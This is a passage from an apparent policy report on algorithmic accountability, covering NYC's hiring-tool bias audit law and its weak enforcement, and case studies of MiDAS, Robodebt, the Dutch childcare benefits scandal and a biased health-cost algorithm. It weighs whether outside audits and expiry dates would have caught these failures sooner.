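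Other reports had almost no connection with real applicants. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there is too little historical data, and some auditors gave made-up applicants randomly generated scores, which should show no bias even if the tool is biased. Employers may also pool data with the vendor's other customers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur attribute part of the difficulty to the city's rules, which leave the auditor to work out how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

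Even a careful audit is hard to interpret when some applicants' race or sex is unknown. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, and the share was 28 percent when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the others.

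### How the city enforced the law

DCWP had told the City Council in June 2025 that it was poorly placed to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task, and had not received many complaints. Applicants can't complain about a tool's decision if they never learn that it rejected them.

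The state comptroller reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Auditors phoned test complaints in to the city's 311 hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in 32 employers' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

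That gap is evidence for auditing the enforcer too, and the 32 employers were also the wrong ones to check. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the names came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published an audit. Reviewing that group can reveal bad audits, but not employers that skipped the audit. DCWP accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, though their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

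The department changed in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy based on enforcing existing city laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and a council bill from the spring would create an office for complaints about AI. More staff can read more audits, and a complaints office might help applicants who know that a tool was involved. Even with these steps, employers still decide whether they are covered, and the audits have no required minimum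 result.

Nobody knows how many applicants biased tools have turned away in New York City since 2023. If every employer had been required to list its screening tools in a public register, with reasons for any it considered exempt, the city could at least have chosen which exemption claims to check.

### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare benefit claims with employers' records and accuse people of fraud. Until August 2015, MiDAS made many of the fraud findings with no human involvement. The accused had to repay the benefits plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds.

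A later state review found that 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 findings with some human involvement. That amounts to about 44,000 false accusations in 22 months. Claimants, their lawyers and local reporters drew attention to the errors, and a federal lawsuit followed in April 2015. A class action for damages ended in a $20 million settlement, which a court approved only in 2024.

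The faults were in the rules the state had automated. The system spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to have earned money while claiming benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the person did not reply within about ten days, the system treated this as fraud.

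An independent audit of outcomes would very probably have caught this within weeks. If an auditor had drawn 20 automated findings at random and phoned the people concerned, about 17 of the findings would have been wrong. But an auditor hired only to check that the software followed its specification could have passed it, because the agency had asked for software that spread the earnings and penalized people who didn't respond. The 44 percent error rate in cases handled by a person suggests that putting staff back in the process without changing the rules would still have left thousands of people falsely accused.

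### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt, a government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began with a pilot in 2015 and became largely automatic in mid-2016. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and was out of work and on benefits for the other half. She reported every payment correctly. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government would treat her as owing it money.

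The arithmetic was correct, so an audit of the calculation alone would have found nothing. The scheme was unlawful because it used an average as proof of a debt and then made the recipient disprove it. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme started. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme, and the tribunal's decisions at that level were not public.

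Australia's Robodebt scheme ran until November 2019. In 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

An expiry date alone might not have helped, since the ministers who wanted the savings would probably have renewed the scheme. If renewal after the first year had required an independent legal opinion, the scheme would probably have ended in 2017. The government did not ask its Solicitor-General for such an opinion until 2019. He concluded in September that the scheme was unlawful, and it stopped within two months.

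### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority began using a risk model in 2013 to choose which childcare benefit applications staff should check for errors or fraud. The country's Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the model had counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data.

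The worst harm came after an application was selected. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and was €300 short on its own contribution could have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. An early official estimate was about 26,000 wronged parents, and the government has since recognized roughly 40,000. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

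Many of these families had no connection with the model. In 2014, for example, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the families, challenged the decisions, and the National Ombudsman criticized the tax authority in August 2017. Two journalists and two members of parliament then kept asking questions until the scale became clear.

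In 2013, an auditor who read the model's list of inputs would have seen nationality on it. Removing it would have spared some families an examination they got because they were foreign. Families who were still flagged would have faced the same repayment rule. An audit of the whole process, including what a flagged family had to pay and how often it won on appeal, would have had a better chance of exposing the rule, though the court's approval of the rule would have been a strong defence against an auditor's objections.

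In 2021 Rotterdam's court of audit warned that the model the city used to pick welfare recipients for investigation could discriminate, and the city stopped using it.

### The health-cost algorithm

Many US hospitals offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with the greatest health needs, and use a commercial algorithm to find them. Such algorithms score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. A large teaching hospital gave them data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the patients' later health and costs, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

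At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and hospitals used that as a measure of how sick the patient was. But Black patients cost the health system about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Ranking patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

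The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it would have passed repeated accuracy tests. An expiry date would not have helped, because the fault was present from the first day and every renewal would have relied on the same measure. The audit found the fault because the researchers asked whether cost was the right thing to predict. The developer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

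Discovery was still slow. When the study came out in October 2019, even its newest data were almost four years old. Nobody had been required to look, and the study depended on one hospital's willingness to share its records.

### Time lost before and after the first warning

The table splits the delay in four of these cases into the time before an outsider gave a clear warning and the time it then took to stop or correct the system. The dates are partly a matter of judgment. The Dutch dates are based on the families whose benefits stopped in 2014 and on the repayment rule, which was older than the model.

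| System | Fault began | Clear outside warning | Stopped or corrected | Months before the warning | Months after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | August 2011 | February 2013 | October 2013 | 18 | 8 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2015 | August 2015 | 18 | 4 |
| Dutch benefits | 2014 | August 2017 | October 2019 | about 36 | 26 |
| Robodebt | July 2016 | March 2017 | November 2019 | 8 | 32 |

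Most of the delay in dealing with MiDAS came before anyone outside the agency had shown what was wrong, and an audit can shorten that period. With Robodebt, the government received a clear ruling against the scheme after eight months but continued it for almost three more years. An expiry date is meant to shorten this second kind of delay, but it works only if the people who decide on renewal have to respond to such warnings.

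### Systems that worked without either condition

All three benefits systems lacked both conditions, but that is weak evidence that the conditions would have helped. If 95 percent of government benefits systems lacked both, there would be an 86 percent chance that three failures picked at random all lacked both, even if audits and expiry dates had no effect. A comparison would also need systems that succeeded, which are harder to find because few people write about software that causes no trouble.

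Kaiser Permanente, a health system that both insures and treats its patients, uses a model in its Northern California hospitals to estimate every hour which patients on ordinary wards are likely to deteriorate. Nurses at a remote center review each alert and phone the ward if they think it is real. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues studied the model's introduction at 19 hospitals and reported in 2020 that patients who triggered an alert were 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals where it was not yet running.

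Kaiser's own researchers built and evaluated this system, and neither an outside audit nor an expiry date was a condition of using it. This is evidence that a high-impact model can be used safely without either. But Kaiser did much of what an auditor would have asked for. It created a comparison group by introducing the model one hospital at a time, counted deaths instead of relying on the model's accuracy, and published the result. It also had a financial reason to find out whether the model worked, because it pays for the care of patients who deteriorate. Michigan's agency had the opposite incentive, since each false accusation brought in money.

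### Audits that passed what later failed

Robodebt did have an outside review, by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated after a wave of complaints and reported in April 2017. The Ombudsman criticized the scheme's letters and its treatment of vulnerable people, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. Ministers then cited the report for more than two years to defend the scheme. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation. A weak review may therefore have prolonged the scheme, as critics of auditing would predict.

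Both audit and expiry were in place for the French medical device company PIP, which made breast implants for about 400,000 women worldwide and secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. EU law required PIP to hold certificates from an outside body and renew them at least every five years. The German firm TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice recorded in 2017 that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

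The PIP case is relevant to AI because the EU's AI Act relies on the same kind of outside body and renewable certificate, although perhaps few AI developers would deliberately deceive an auditor as PIP did, and an implant is easier to inspect than a model. A second inspector who arrived unannounced, as the engineers in Gujarat did, and sent one implant to a laboratory could have ended the fraud years earlier.

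Some failures, like Knight Capital's, are over within an hour, so a renewal date could not interrupt them. But a good auditor might have noticed beforehand that the firm had no automatic way to block its orders.
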